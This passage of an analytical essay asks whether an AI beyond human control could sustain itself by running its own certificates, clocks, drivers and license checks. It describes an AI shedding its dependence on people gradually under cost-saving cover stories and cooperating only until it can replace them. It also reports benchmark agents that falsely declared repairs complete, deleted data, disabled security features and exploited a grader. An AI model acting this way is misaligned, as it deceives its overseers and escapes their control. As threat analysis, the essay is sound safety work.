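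One commenter thought the idea would fail, but their reasoning supports part of it. The commenter wrote that terrorists and other conspirators have to trust each other, and that governments catch them because some members talk, voluntarily or under pressure. AIs would escape this problem because they wouldn't have to trust unreliable humans with a secret. But an AI that recruits human allies to rent its servers does have to trust them, and the more it relies on people who know what it is, the more it faces this problem too.

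An AI can avoid informants by using people who don't know they are helping it, but a vendor that never agreed to help an AI can stop once it finds out. Karnofsky suggests that an AI's headquarters might eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. That deterrence would protect a license agreement less well than a building, because a company's refusal to renew a license isn't an attack. The AI would have to threaten the company specifically to change its mind.

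However, refusal may work slowly. If people discovered the AI today and stopped renewing its certificates, a certificate with ten months left would remain valid for that time unless someone revoked it. The AI might find a substitute before it expired.

Another person replied to Noosphere89 that dependencies would restrain an AI only if it couldn't break them, and that a superhuman AI eventually could. It might cooperate while people gave it things that were very hard to replace, then stop once it was sure it could replace them. Or it might remove the dependencies gradually, without doing anything drastic.

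Non-physical upkeep would suit a gradual approach. An AI that ran a company's data centers could move one hosted service onto the company's own machines, then replace a licensed program with an open-source one, and explain both as ways to save money. It would probably depend longest on signatures that only a manufacturer can give, because to do without them it would have to replace the hardware or obtain the manufacturer's key.

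## Certificates and clocks inside a network the AI controls

An AI that administers every machine in a network could renew the network's internal certificates and set its clocks without anyone's permission. A machine accepts a certificate if the signer is on the machine's trust list, and the administrator decides what goes on that list. A clock is good enough for most purposes if it matches the other clocks in the network.

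### Running a private certificate authority

To create a private certificate authority, an operator generates a pair of keys. The operator then uses the private key to sign the authority's own certificate, called a root certificate, because there is no higher authority to sign it. The standard setup tool for Kubernetes automatically creates three authorities for each cluster, including one for the cluster's database, unless the operator supplies existing ones.

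The operator then adds the root certificate to the trust list of every machine that must check certificates. This can be a lot of work in a large organization. The US Defense Department runs its own certificate authorities, but *Apple Support*, a National Defense University help page, says modern operating systems don't trust them by default. The department therefore distributes a program called InstallRoot, which adds its certificates to Windows machines and browsers.

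A machine without the root can't verify the signature on InstallRoot itself. DoD PKE's *InstallRoot 5.6 User Guide* (2023) therefore tells administrators to check the root's fingerprint (a short code computed from the certificate) by telephoning the department. An AI wouldn't need to call anyone about its own network's root, because it could copy the root directly to machines it already administered. In the air-gapped version of Google's cloud, which has no connection to outside networks, administrators can add an authority to one list and the software copies the change to every zone (Google, *Add custom CAs to the system trust bundle*).

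To get a certificate, a machine generates its own keys and sends the authority a request containing its public key and the name it claims. The authority must check that claim before signing. For some server certificates, Kubernetes leaves the approval to the operator or to an add-on program. An add-on that checked only part of the request could let an intruder on one machine obtain certificates in the names of other machines. To check requests properly, an AI would need an accurate inventory of its machines, which it would need for other work anyway.

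Renewal repeats this process before the old certificate expires. In a Kubernetes cluster, the operator runs the renewal command on each control machine and then restarts the control software, because some components can't load a new certificate while running. MicroShift, Red Hat's cluster software for small devices, does more of this automatically. It leaves a one-year certificate alone for five months, then replaces it at any restart during the next three. After eight months, it can restart itself to replace the certificate.

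Sometimes an operator must revoke a certificate, usually because someone has stolen its private key. The authority signs a dated list of revoked certificates, and other machines download it. This creates another deadline, since a machine that requires a recent list may reject good certificates if the list is out of date. Short lifetimes reduce the need for revocation because a stolen certificate soon expires. The Kubernetes tool, for instance, can issue a user certificate that lasts 24 hours.

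Replacing the root takes more planning. The operator adds a new root to every trust list alongside the old one, issues new certificates from it, and removes the old root once nothing depends on it. The Defense Department's roots overlap in this way. EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025* lists three, which expire in December 2029, July 2032 and June 2041.

Every step in running a private certificate authority uses a key the operator generated or access the operator already has, so the authority can keep working even if outside companies refuse to serve the AI or no longer exist.

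### Choosing how long certificates last

The operator can change Kubernetes' default certificate lifetimes of one year and ten years. Longer lifetimes would weaken the skeptic's argument about the number of deadlines. If the certificates in the earlier invented example lasted ten years and their expiry dates were spread evenly, the operator would have 50 renewals a year instead of 500. The chance of missing at least one would fall from 39% to 5% in the first year, and from 92% to 22% over five years.

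The disadvantage of long-lived certificates is that a stolen key stays useful for longer. An AI with human opponents might prefer short lifetimes and accept the extra renewals. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, it would have less reason to worry about theft.

Protecting the root key can also require physical work. One of the safest places to keep it is a computer with no network connection, but then someone has to go to that computer each time the key is used to sign something. An AI without robots or human helpers would have to keep the key somewhere it could reach over its network. It could use a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. Google uses such modules to protect encryption keys in its air-gapped cloud.

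### When administrative access isn't enough

*Kubernetes certificate expiry* explains how an expired certificate can lock an operator out of the tools needed to fix the problem. The cluster's components communicate through a central program, the API server. Once the certificates expire, the API server can't reach the cluster's database, the scheduler can't start new work, and the administrator's usual command-line tool rejects the server.

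An AI that could reach the cluster only through the API server would be locked out too. But the authority that signed the expired certificates is normally valid for years longer, and its key is still on the control machine's disk. Anyone who can log in to that machine directly can use the key to issue new certificates, so an AI could prepare by keeping a separate way to log in. If it ran on the cluster, it would probably have time to make the repair, because programs that are already running usually continue when the control software fails.

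HPE's *Kubernetes Certificate Management* warns customers of one HPE product that their cluster will become unusable if its one-year certificates expire, and advises them to contact HPE support about a month beforehand. The instructions use the standard Kubernetes tool to check the dates, so customers probably need the support staff's knowledge rather than a secret only HPE has. An AI that understood Kubernetes might therefore not need to contact support.

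A manufacturer's trust list can be harder to change if it is in signed firmware, which an administrator might be unable to edit. Google's *Rotate package validation certificate* describes an air-gapped appliance that checks Google's software releases against a root certificate. This appliance stores the root in an ordinary configuration entry, which an administrator with the right permissions can edit. Operators must replace the root when instructed to in a release notice or a warning during an upgrade.

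A tenant can run a private certificate authority for its own virtual machines, but the cloud provider could copy the tenant's keys from memory or change the time the machines receive. The provider may also know best which machine is which. The Kubernetes documentation suggests that operators who want automatic approval of server certificates ask their cloud provider for a service that can independently verify each machine's identity.

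### Where a cluster gets the time

Data centers get the time from navigation satellites, internet time servers or their own atomic clocks. According to Facebook's *Open sourcing a more precise time appliance* (2021), many companies use public time servers, so a lost connection or a failed outside service can cause outages or let their clocks drift. Facebook built a device that combines a satellite receiver with a miniature atomic clock. The receiver still depends on government-maintained satellites, but the atomic clock can stay accurate for a while without them.

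Computers can also keep time together without any outside source. The University of Delaware's *Orphan Mode* (2011) explains how the Network Time Protocol does this. If a group of servers loses contact with every source of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world standard, the software waits five minutes by default and then makes one of the servers the reference. The other machines all choose the same server by comparing numbers computed from the servers' network addresses, and they switch to another if that server fails.

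Red Hat's *Setting up chrony in an isolated network* gives similar instructions for networks that never connect to the internet. The administrator tells the main server how fast its clock usually drifts, and the software corrects for it. After a reboot, the server sets its clock to the average of the times on nearby machines.

An error shared by every clock in the network causes little trouble, because the certificate authority uses the same time as the machines that check its certificates. If the whole network is an hour slow, a new one-year certificate starts and ends an hour late by UTC, but every machine in the network accepts it for exactly one year. Some databases need their servers' clocks to match within a small fraction of a second, but they also compare those clocks only with each other.

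A sudden clock reset is more dangerous than slow drift, because machines that all restarted with their factory date would reject the network's certificates. The operator could fix this by setting an approximate date, no earlier than the date of the newest file on disk. An AI that ran only on those machines would need a startup program to set the date before the AI could run again.

### How far an isolated clock drifts

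Inaccurate clocks would cause an isolated network more trouble if it later needed to log in to a partner's system. Windows networks use a login protocol called Kerberos, which puts the time in its messages so that an attacker can't record a login and send it again later. Microsoft's *Maximum tolerance for computer clock synchronization* gives five minutes as the default limit on the difference between the two clocks. A US military security rule listed on STIG Viewer, *Windows Server 2025 computer clock synchronization tolerance must be limited to five* (2026), also allows no more than five minutes.

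A day has 86,400 seconds, so a clock that runs fast or slow by a constant fraction e gains or loses 86,400 × e seconds a day. Its error exceeds a tolerance of T seconds after T / (86,400 × e) days.

Silicon Labs' *Real-Time Clock (RTC) Drift Management* gives an accuracy of 20 parts per million for a high-quality quartz crystal. At that rate a clock gains or loses 1.728 seconds a day, so after about 174 days it would be five minutes off and the partner's system would reject the login. An ordinary crystal, at 250 parts per million, would reach that limit in two weeks. Most notebook and desktop computers allow an error of 25 parts per million, according to McDonald's *Calibration Methods for GreenCLKs* (2014), and at that rate they would reach the limit in about 139 days.

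Those are close to worst cases, since many clocks drift less than their specifications allow and software can correct a steady drift. If the operator measured the drift before losing the outside time source and corrected 90% of it, the high-quality crystal would take almost five years to reach the limit.

A rubidium clock uses rubidium atoms to correct a quartz oscillator. According to Meinberg, which makes time servers, its most basic quartz clock may be 16 seconds off after a year without satellite signals, and its rubidium clock 8 milliseconds. These figures assume that satellites had corrected the clock for a day beforehand and that the temperature stayed constant.

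The rate at which these clocks drift changes over time. The rubidium clock's rate may be wrong by 5 parts in 10 billion at the end of a year. If that error grew steadily from zero, its average over the year would be half as large, which would produce the 8 milliseconds that Meinberg gives. If it kept growing at the same pace, the total error after t years would be 0.008 × t² seconds. It would reach five minutes after about 194 years, probably long after the clock had failed.

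| Clock | Largest expected error | Time until it is five minutes off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quartz crystal | 21.6 seconds a day | 14 days |
| Typical desktop computer | 2.2 seconds a day | 139 days |
| High-quality quartz crystal | 1.7 seconds a day | 174 days |
| Time server with basic quartz | 16 seconds in the first year | about 4 years |
| Time server with rubidium | 8 milliseconds in the first year | about 194 years |

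Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested an even better system, a commercial time server with a cesium atomic clock. They let satellites correct it for about 30 days, then switched off the satellite signal and measured its drift in separate tests of 14, 30 and 60 days. ORNL's *Technical Bulletin #007* (2025) reports average drifts between 4.7 and 9.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) a day. The drift accelerated during the longest test, from about 6 nanoseconds a day in the first 15 days to about 13 in the last 15. The equipment cost roughly $70,000. The laboratory was interested in power grids and mobile networks, and an AI would need far less accuracy for Kerberos.

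Clock drift affects certificates even less than logins. Without corrections, the high-quality quartz clock would be less than two hours off after ten years. A computer using it could misjudge whether an outside certificate was valid only within two hours of the start or end of the certificate's validity period.

### Two failures at the US time service

In December 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains official civilian time in the United States, had clock problems at two of its sites.

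All the internet time servers at the NIST campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland, relied on a single cesium clock. Sherman (2025), in *Atomic time source failure at NIST Gaithersburg campus*, reported that the clock failed on December 6 and that its time jumped by about 10 milliseconds. One server detected the jump and stopped giving out the time, but others continued because the error was too small to trigger their automatic checks. The site had a spare clock, which staff planned to install three days after the failure.

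The NIST campus in Boulder, Colorado, lost utility power on December 17, according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns several of its Internet Time Service servers may be inaccurate*. Patla (2025), in *NIST station missing data*, attributed the trouble to a planned outage ahead of severe weather and a backup power failure. A backup generator ran for two days before failing, according to Sherman's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025). Batteries kept the clocks running for about two hours. Staff on site then started a reserve diesel generator, switched the laboratory to it, and protected the temperature control for the most sensitive clocks.

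The effect on users was negligible. Sherman's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) gives a maximum error of 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) in the time sent to the internet servers. The internet typically adds about a millisecond of uncertainty, 200 times as much. By December 21, staff had used a backup system to bring the official time back to within a few nanoseconds of UTC.

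Even the larger error at Gaithersburg was 30,000 times smaller than the Kerberos limit. An AI could protect itself against a similar failure by comparing several clocks and ignoring any that disagreed with the rest. The other repairs would be harder for it to do alone, because people at NIST had to start a generator and install a replacement clock. If the AI only needed its own machines to agree, losing an atomic clock would matter much less than losing power.

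### Isolated networks that already exist

Google's air-gapped cloud shows that a company can run a modern computing system, including GPUs and AI models, without an internet connection. Google's datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". The cloud has its own certificate service, and its trust lists include an internal root, according to Google's *Fetch GDC trust bundles*. For the appliance version, Google's *Configure an external NTP server* describes an outside time source as optional.

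The system still depends on outside companies. Google surveys the customer's site, and a hardware company ships the racks. Someone downloads the software and manuals on a connected computer, carries them in on a portable drive, and verifies that the copies are intact. The service that scans stored software for security flaws also needs periodic updates to its list of known flaws.

The Defense Department controls its own root keys but also relies on outsiders. InstallRoot runs on Windows and needs other Microsoft software. DoD Cyber Exchange lists the outside certificate authorities that the department accepts and the addresses where its machines can check whether those authorities have revoked a certificate. For disconnected networks, the InstallRoot guide tells administrators to download the latest file of trusted authorities elsewhere and put it on a local server or on each workstation.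 The department produces that file, so the disconnected network depends on another part of the same organization.

These cases are good evidence that internal certificates and clocks don't require a permanent connection to an outside company. They are weaker evidence about how long a network could last without new supplies, because both organizations keep bringing in updates and employ people to install them. "In perpetuity" in Google's datasheet refers only to the missing connection, so the software may still need replacing. Some of that software also comes with commercial conditions that an isolated certificate authority can't satisfy. For example, customers have to bring their own licenses for the databases and security tools from other companies that Google offers in the air-gapped cloud's marketplace.

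## License checks and drivers

Some license checks run entirely on the customer's machines, so they work even in a network as isolated as Google's air-gapped cloud. But the vendor then has no control over the machine that does the checking.

### Three forms of license check

The simplest license check uses a dated, signed file. The file lists the product, the customer, the number of machines allowed and an end date, and the vendor signs it with its private key. When the product starts, it verifies the signature with a matching public key it contains and compares the end date with the machine's clock. If either test fails, the product may switch off some features or not start at all.

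Companies with many machines often run a license server on site. A company might have 200 engineers but pay for only 50 of them to use a design program at once. Each copy of the program checks out a license from the server when it opens and returns it when it closes. The server usually reads the limit of 50 from a signed file. A fault in this one server can stop every copy of the program.

Other products, such as Virtuozzo's cluster software, check their license with a server that the vendor runs. If the server confirms that the license is active, the product keeps working until the next check. Many products allow a grace period in case the connection fails. The vendor can end the license at any time by changing an entry in its database.

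An operator can't forge a signed license file without the vendor's private key. But the signature has no effect unless code in the product checks it and acts on the result. With a signed file or an on-site license server, all of this code runs on machines that the operator administers, and an administrator can read and change the software on them. Vendors try to make the code hard to understand and alter, which makes changing it harder but not impossible. An AI with administrative control would therefore be limited mostly by its skill.

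If the vendor's server only returns yes or no to a license check, the code that acts on the result is still on the operator's machine. But changing the local copy of the software can't restore functions that the server itself performs, such as storing data or doing calculations.

License agreements usually forbid customers to alter the checks, and a vendor can sue those who do. The threat of a lawsuit would deter an AI that needed to look like an ordinary customer. It wouldn't matter if everyone were dead, and it would matter less where the courts don't protect the vendor, as with some Russian organizations that used software without licenses after Western companies left in 2022.

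### Locks hidden in Polish trains

Engineers in Poland once had to find and remove code of this kind from trains without the manufacturer's help. Nobody had told the trains' owners that the code existed.

In spring 2022 an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), finished the mandatory overhaul of the first of eleven Impuls trains. Newag, the Polish company that built the trains, had bid for the same work at a higher price. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) recounts that SPS followed some 20,000 pages of Newag's instructions and the onboard computer showed the train as ready, but no power reached the motors. A second train failed in the same way after its overhaul. Newag refused to help, and the railway eventually had to cut its timetable.

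SPS hired three engineers, two of them from Dragon Sector, a group known for winning hacking competitions. They had no documentation for the onboard computer, and the development kit could load new software but couldn't copy out the existing software. One of their two spare computers stopped responding during an experiment. Eventually they found a debugging interface and copied the memory byte by byte, then improved a standard analysis tool to handle the computer's unusual processor. They compared memory from working and stopped trains and found stored values that differed. After about two months they got the first train to start, less than an hour before the railway's representatives arrived.

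Learning why the trains had stopped took months more. Some had code that disabled them after at least ten days at one of several independent workshops, which the computer identified by satellite position. In others, the condition was a replaced part, a distance of a million kilometers or a date. The engineers examined 29 trains and found that 24 had functions not described in the official instructions.

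The date condition contained a mistake. It required the day to be at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. The programmer probably meant "any time after November 21, 2021", when the train was due for maintenance, but the code could act only in the last days of November and December. The train was out of service on those days in 2021, so it broke down a year late.

Newag denies putting locks in its software. It demanded that the railways withdraw the repaired trains, according to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*. It has also sued SPS and the engineers in two courts. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) puts the claims at more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk.

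The sources disagree about how complete the repair was. According to BadCyber, the engineers' tool could fix every affected train. *Newag admits*, a later article by Woźniak, explains that the engineers changed only stored settings, not the program itself, because the railways would have needed to recertify new software before running it on public tracks. They therefore left the train with the date condition unrepaired, and it still locked itself twice a year.

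An AI working on its own computers wouldn't need a railway regulator's approval, and it could read most data center software directly from disk. It would have more trouble with a device like the train computer, which someone had to connect to equipment, repair when a capacitor burned and carry to the workshop. The AI would also have to know to look for hidden conditions in the code. Setting the clock forward on a spare machine would reveal code triggered by a date, but not code triggered by a new part or a move to a different building.

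### Replacing a licensed product

An operator can also replace a licensed product with an open-source one, which has no license check and comes with its source code. Linux and Kubernetes, two large parts of a typical AI cluster, are already open source. But replacing a commercial product that a company has used for years can be slow.

VMware makes software for running virtual machines. Broadcom bought the company in late 2023, stopped selling permanent licenses and moved customers to subscriptions. CloudBolt's *The Mass VMware Exodus That Never Was* (2026) reports the results of a research firm's January 2026 survey of 302 senior IT managers at North American companies with at least 1,000 employees. The survey found that 86% were reducing their use of VMware but only 4%, or about 12 companies, had left it completely.

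When explaining why alternatives had failed, 25% of respondents named the complexity and risk of moving, 23% unexpectedly high costs and 21% technical limitations. One respondent wrote that undoing a decade of dependencies was taking 18 to 24 months. heise online's *Two years after Broadcom acquisition* presents this as the typical time, but Channel Dive correctly attributes it to a single respondent.

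CloudBolt commissioned the survey and sells help with such moves, so it has an interest in making them sound urgent and difficult. The survey also doesn't measure how fast a company could leave if it had to. These customers could keep paying, and the typical price increase was 25 to 49%, so many may have judged that a quick move wasn't worth the risk. Sixty-two percent of respondents called the obstacles difficult but manageable.

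An AI might move faster than these companies because it wouldn't need to retrain staff or wait for a budget, and it could test replacements for many machines in parallel. It would still face the same technical limitations, and it would have to choose the replacement carefully. In the survey, 72% of the workloads that companies were moving went to public clouds. A cloud provider can close the account, so a company that moves there is much more dependent on its provider than it was under a license.

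When the AI starts matters as much as how fast it works. A replacement that takes 18 months to build will be ready in time if the AI starts two years before the vendor refuses to renew. If the AI starts only when the vendor refuses, with three months left on the license, it would have to alter the license check or do without the product for 15 months.

### What a driver does

Suppose a program uses a GPU to multiply two large tables of numbers. One part of the driver translates the program's request into the GPU's instructions. Another part, which runs inside the operating system's kernel, reserves memory for the numbers, places commands in a queue that the GPU can read, and notifies the GPU by writing to a particular address. The GPU signals when it has finished or when an error occurs, and the driver passes the result back to the program.

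To write a GPU driver, a programmer has to know the right addresses, the command format and the instructions the GPU executes. The manufacturer knows all of this but may choose not to publish it.

An AI could go a long time without a new driver if it kept the same device and kernel. The operator might want a newer kernel, perhaps to fix a security flaw, but the old driver may not work with it if the kernel's internal interfaces have changed. This problem is easier to fix than it used to be for NVIDIA's recent GPUs, because since 2022 the company has published source code for the kernel part of its driver, which a programmer can adapt to a new kernel. CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use to run computations on the GPU, is still largely closed, but it depends less directly on the kernel.

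### A driver without documentation

Asahi Linux is a volunteer project to run Linux on Macs that use Apple's own chips. Apple released the first of these, the M1, in November 2020 and published no documentation for its GPU.

Alyssa Rosenzweig, a graphics programmer, began studying the GPU in January 2021. She ran small graphics programs on macOS, Apple's operating system, and recorded what Apple's driver placed in memory for the GPU to read. Then she changed one detail in a program, recorded again, and compared the two recordings to infer what a particular group of bits meant. Dougall Johnson, another developer, worked out much of the GPU's instruction set.

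The kernel part of the driver needed a different method because it communicates directly with the hardware. The project wrote a small program that runs underneath macOS and logs how macOS uses the hardware. In 2022 a developer known as Asahi Lina studied these logs, built a prototype and then wrote a Linux driver. The GPU contains a small processor that runs Apple's firmware, and the driver has to exchange large, complicated data structures with it. If a mistake crashed the firmware, she had to restart the whole computer.

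The project's handful of developers wrote a complete graphics driver for an undocumented GPU in 37 months. They released the first public version in December 2022, 23 months after Rosenzweig began. It was usable and supported an old version of OpenGL, a standard set of graphics commands. In February 2024, the driver passed the official tests for OpenGL 4.6, the latest version.

Their method depended on having a working copy of Apple's driver to observe. An AI would have the same advantage with almost any device it inherited, because the manufacturer's driver would still be installed on some machine even if the manufacturer were gone. Asahi's driver leaves Apple's firmware in place. Replacing firmware is a separate problem, which has long held back Nouveau, an independent driver for NVIDIA's GPUs.

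Much of this work is changing one thing, running a test and comparing the results, which an AI could repeat day and night on many machines. But a data center GPU also has to exchange data with thousands of others at full speed. Asahi's driver runs a single chip in a personal computer, so it's weaker evidence of how long a driver for a large cluster would take to write.

### AI on large software projects

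In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to a different programming language. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days with one engineer supervising. A team of programmers would normally need a long time to do this much work. This suggests that the amount of code in a driver or cluster manager would no longer be much of an obstacle.

A port is easier than Asahi's task in one important way, because the agents can read the original program and compare the new version's behavior with it. Rosenzweig had no source code to translate and had to discover what the hardware did. Unlike the Bun port, upkeep has no end and, in the cases that matter here, no human supervisor.

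METR's time horizons are a broader measure of AI ability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not long enough.

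Sixteen hours is two working days. Starting the first Newag train took two months, which would be about 320 hours for one engineer working full time, or 20 times as long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow 20-fold in a little over a year.

That calculation doesn't measure reliability, because it still allows the agent to fail half the time. Such a rate may be acceptable for a driver test that someone can retry tomorrow, but it would be disastrous when replacing the certificate authority of a running cluster, for example. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can run without supervision. An agent may finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in much less time, so success on it isn't evidence that the agent could run a server for even 16 hours.

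### AI agents on broken servers

Researchers have tested more directly whether AI agents can operate servers. They break a computer system on purpose and ask an agent to diagnose or repair it. Most of these tests use Kubernetes clusters.

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) asked agents to identify the cause of a Kubernetes failure. Even the leading models scored below 50% when the benchmark came out in May. It builds on IBM's earlier ITBench, which also asked agents to make repairs but counted a repair as successful once the alert had cleared. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a weak test because an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs without fixing anything.

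SREGym uses live systems with 90 different failures and grades both the diagnosis and the repair. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond Kubernetes to include physical servers, storage systems and databases. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on realistic business applications and kept sending traffic to each system after the agent had finished.

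| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual time limit | Best system | Its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, May 2026 | 90 | 30 minutes | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% |
| InfraBench, August 2026 | 12 | 30 minutes | Claude Code with Fable 5 | 77.8% |
| Incident-Arena, October 2026 | 20 | 60 minutes | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 64.3% |

The three rates aren't comparable because the tasks and the standards differ. SREGym's rate covers runs with both a correct diagnosis and a successful repair. The models it tested were several months behind the newest ones by October.

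Some of the InfraBench tasks closely resemble the upkeep of an AI's own data center. In one, the agent had to restore power to a physical server through its remote management controls, and nearly every agent succeeded. An AI that crashed a GPU while developing a driver could use the same kind of controls to restart the machine without anyone touching it. Another task came from a real incident at a university computing center. Staff had rebuilt a server, and its new key did not match the one in a central registry, so other machines rejected it. Strong agents fixed the keys and restored the service, but almost all of them did not close the incident record.

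Agents did much worse on unfamiliar failures. In SREGym, Claude Code's success rate fell from 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks to 28.2% on 13 problems of new types, and two other systems' rates fell further. In one of the new problems, a server intermittently failed to read data from its disk. Clark and colleagues describe runs by two systems, which blamed the application every time and never checked the disk. An AI that made this mistake on its own cluster might keep rewriting working software while the disk failed.

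Agents in SREGym fixed between 22 and 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, depending on the system and conditions. Sometimes a common remedy worked anyway, and sometimes the agents saw that the fault was still there and tried again.

Human specialists still had a large lead in at least one kind of work, database repair. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of the problems and the best automated system fixed 17.9%.

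### Repairs that looked finished

Agents in Incident-Arena often found the right repair, but some attempts still failed. The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts with usable records, they eventually took every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

About half of the attempts that failed despite a full repair failed only because the system hadn't recovered when the agent said it was done. A queue of delayed work might still have been draining, or duplicate records from the original fault might have remained. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things after the repair. In one common case, it set a limit on database connections correctly, then raised it past the permitted maximum.

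Agents also usually failed to notice when they had done only part of the work. On tasks with several faults, they made 595 partial repairs and declared 549 of them complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Across eight models, moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the success rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, while the average cost more than doubled.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted their checks by purpose. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a system worked again, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would survive events such as a restart, and 38.9% of those on whether the agent had cleaned up afterward. The last figure comes from only two tasks, so it may not hold for other kinds of work.

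Agents occasionally made matters worse. In one InfraBench task, the agent had to recover data from a database's log. With 13 of the 18 systems, the agent at least once opened the database before copying the log, which damaged evidence it needed. Other agents deleted live data, or switched off a security feature on every machine in a cluster because it interfered with one program. A human operator might restore a backup after such a mistake, but an AI working alone could do so only if it had made the backup and stored it where the mistake couldn't affect it.

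Some agents looked for ways around the test. In an early version of Incident-Arena, one found a flaw that let it run its own code on the machine that graded it. This is some evidence that an agent can get into a system that was meant to be closed to it, and a license check on the operator's own machine would often be less protected. But the test wasn't designed to measure reverse engineering, and a single case can't establish how often agents would succeed.

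### Months without supervision

The longest of these server tests gives an agent one hour. Incident-Arena then monitors the system for three more minutes and restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. An AI maintaining its own computers would have to keep them working for years.

Small failure rates add up over that time. Suppose a cluster has ten serious incidents in a year, and the AI has an independent 64.3% chance of repairing each one on the first attempt. The chance that it repairs all ten the first time is 0.643^10, or about 1.2%. The cluster could still keep running, because many failed repairs do no lasting harm and the AI could try again.

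Retries help less than one might expect. With three attempts at each of the 12 InfraBench tasks, the best system got a perfect result on only 10, or 83.3%. If every attempt had the same independent 77.8% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 98.9% of the time. The system failed the other two tasks on every attempt, probably because it kept missing the same thing. A different model might notice it, so an AI could gain more by asking another model to check its work than by trying again.

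These retries also started from a fresh copy of the broken system. On a real cluster, a second attempt starts with whatever the first one left behind. Over several months, an AI would have to work with its own forgotten settings, partial repairs and incident records, and none of these benchmarks tests how well it would do that.

The tests in Incident-Arena are also easier than self-maintenance because the agent's model ran on the developer's servers, so a failure in the test cluster could not stop it. An AI that ran on the cluster it was repairing would lack this protection unless another copy of it ran elsewhere.

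In other ways the tests are harder. The agent has limited time and can't come back to check its work, while a permanent operator could return an hour later, see that the queue was still full and finish the repair. A permanent operator could also prepare tools in advance. Stratus, an agent built to repair servers, can undo a failed repair before trying another. With Sonnet 4.6 it repaired 78.5% of the SREGym problems, slightly more than Claude Code did with the same model, although it correctly diagnosed fewer.

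Repairs that don't survive a restart are harder to catch this way, because the system can look healthy for months. In Incident-Arena, 782 of the 1,948 failures included a change that was in place when the agent finished but disappeared after a restart or when the fault came back. If an AI repaired a server with an AMD EPYC 7002 chip on day 50 without making the change permanent, it might not discover the mistake until it restarted the server to avoid the chip's 1,044-day flaw. Every server it had repaired the same way could fail during the same round of restarts.

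## Firmware that only the vendor can sign

An administrator can rewrite a license check or a driver because both run on the server's main processor, from files the administrator controls. Firmware is harder to replace. GPUs, storage drives and network cards have their own small processors, many of which reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed.

### How a device checks its firmware

Before releasing new firmware, the manufacturer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The manufacturer then uses its private key to compute a signature from the hash and distributes the signature with the file.

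When the device starts, a small program in its permanent memory computes the firmware's hash again, then combines the signature with the manufacturer's public key. If the result matches the hash, the device runs the firmware. Otherwise, it stops or goes back to an older copy. An administrator can't edit the program or the key because the factory fixed both in the chip.

Small numbers are enough to show the arithmetic of RSA, a common signature method. Suppose the manufacturer picks the prime numbers 5 and 11 and multiplies them to get n = 55. It publishes n and a public exponent, 3. To find the secret exponent, it subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, which gives 4 × 10 = 40. It then needs a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. The number 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81. If "mod 55" means the remainder after division by 55, the two calculations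 are:

- **Signing:** signature = hash^27 mod 55
- **Checking:** hash = signature^3 mod 55

For firmware with a hash of 8, the manufacturer computes 8^27 mod 55 and gets the signature 2. The device cubes 2, gets 8 and accepts the firmware. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 9 but keeps the old signature, the device still gets 8 from the signature and rejects the file. The correct signature for 9 is 4, because 4^3 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 55. The manufacturer can find that signature at once with the exponent 27. Anyone else has to guess it or work out the exponent, which is easy after factoring 55 into 5 and 11.

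A signature for the hash 8 is unusually easy to forge because it is the ordinary cube root of 8, which is 2. Real systems prevent this by padding the hash to roughly the length of n before signing it.

### The cost of calculating a private key

A real RSA key often has an n of 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues set a record by factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit number that a security company had published as a challenge. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

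They used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for such numbers on ordinary computers. The work it requires grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The exponent is about 54.84 for an 829-bit number and 81.02 for a 2,048-bit number. The difference is about 26.2, so factoring the larger number takes roughly 230 billion times as much work. Scaling up from RSA-250 gives about 600 trillion core-years, or about 600,000 years on a billion cores. The formula omits some smaller terms and the memory required, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the calculation would still take a billion cores about 600 years.

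Greater intelligence would help only if it led to a much faster factoring method. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, so an AI might find one. But mathematicians have worked on the number field sieve since around 1990 without changing the basic rate at which its running time grows with the size of the number being factored.

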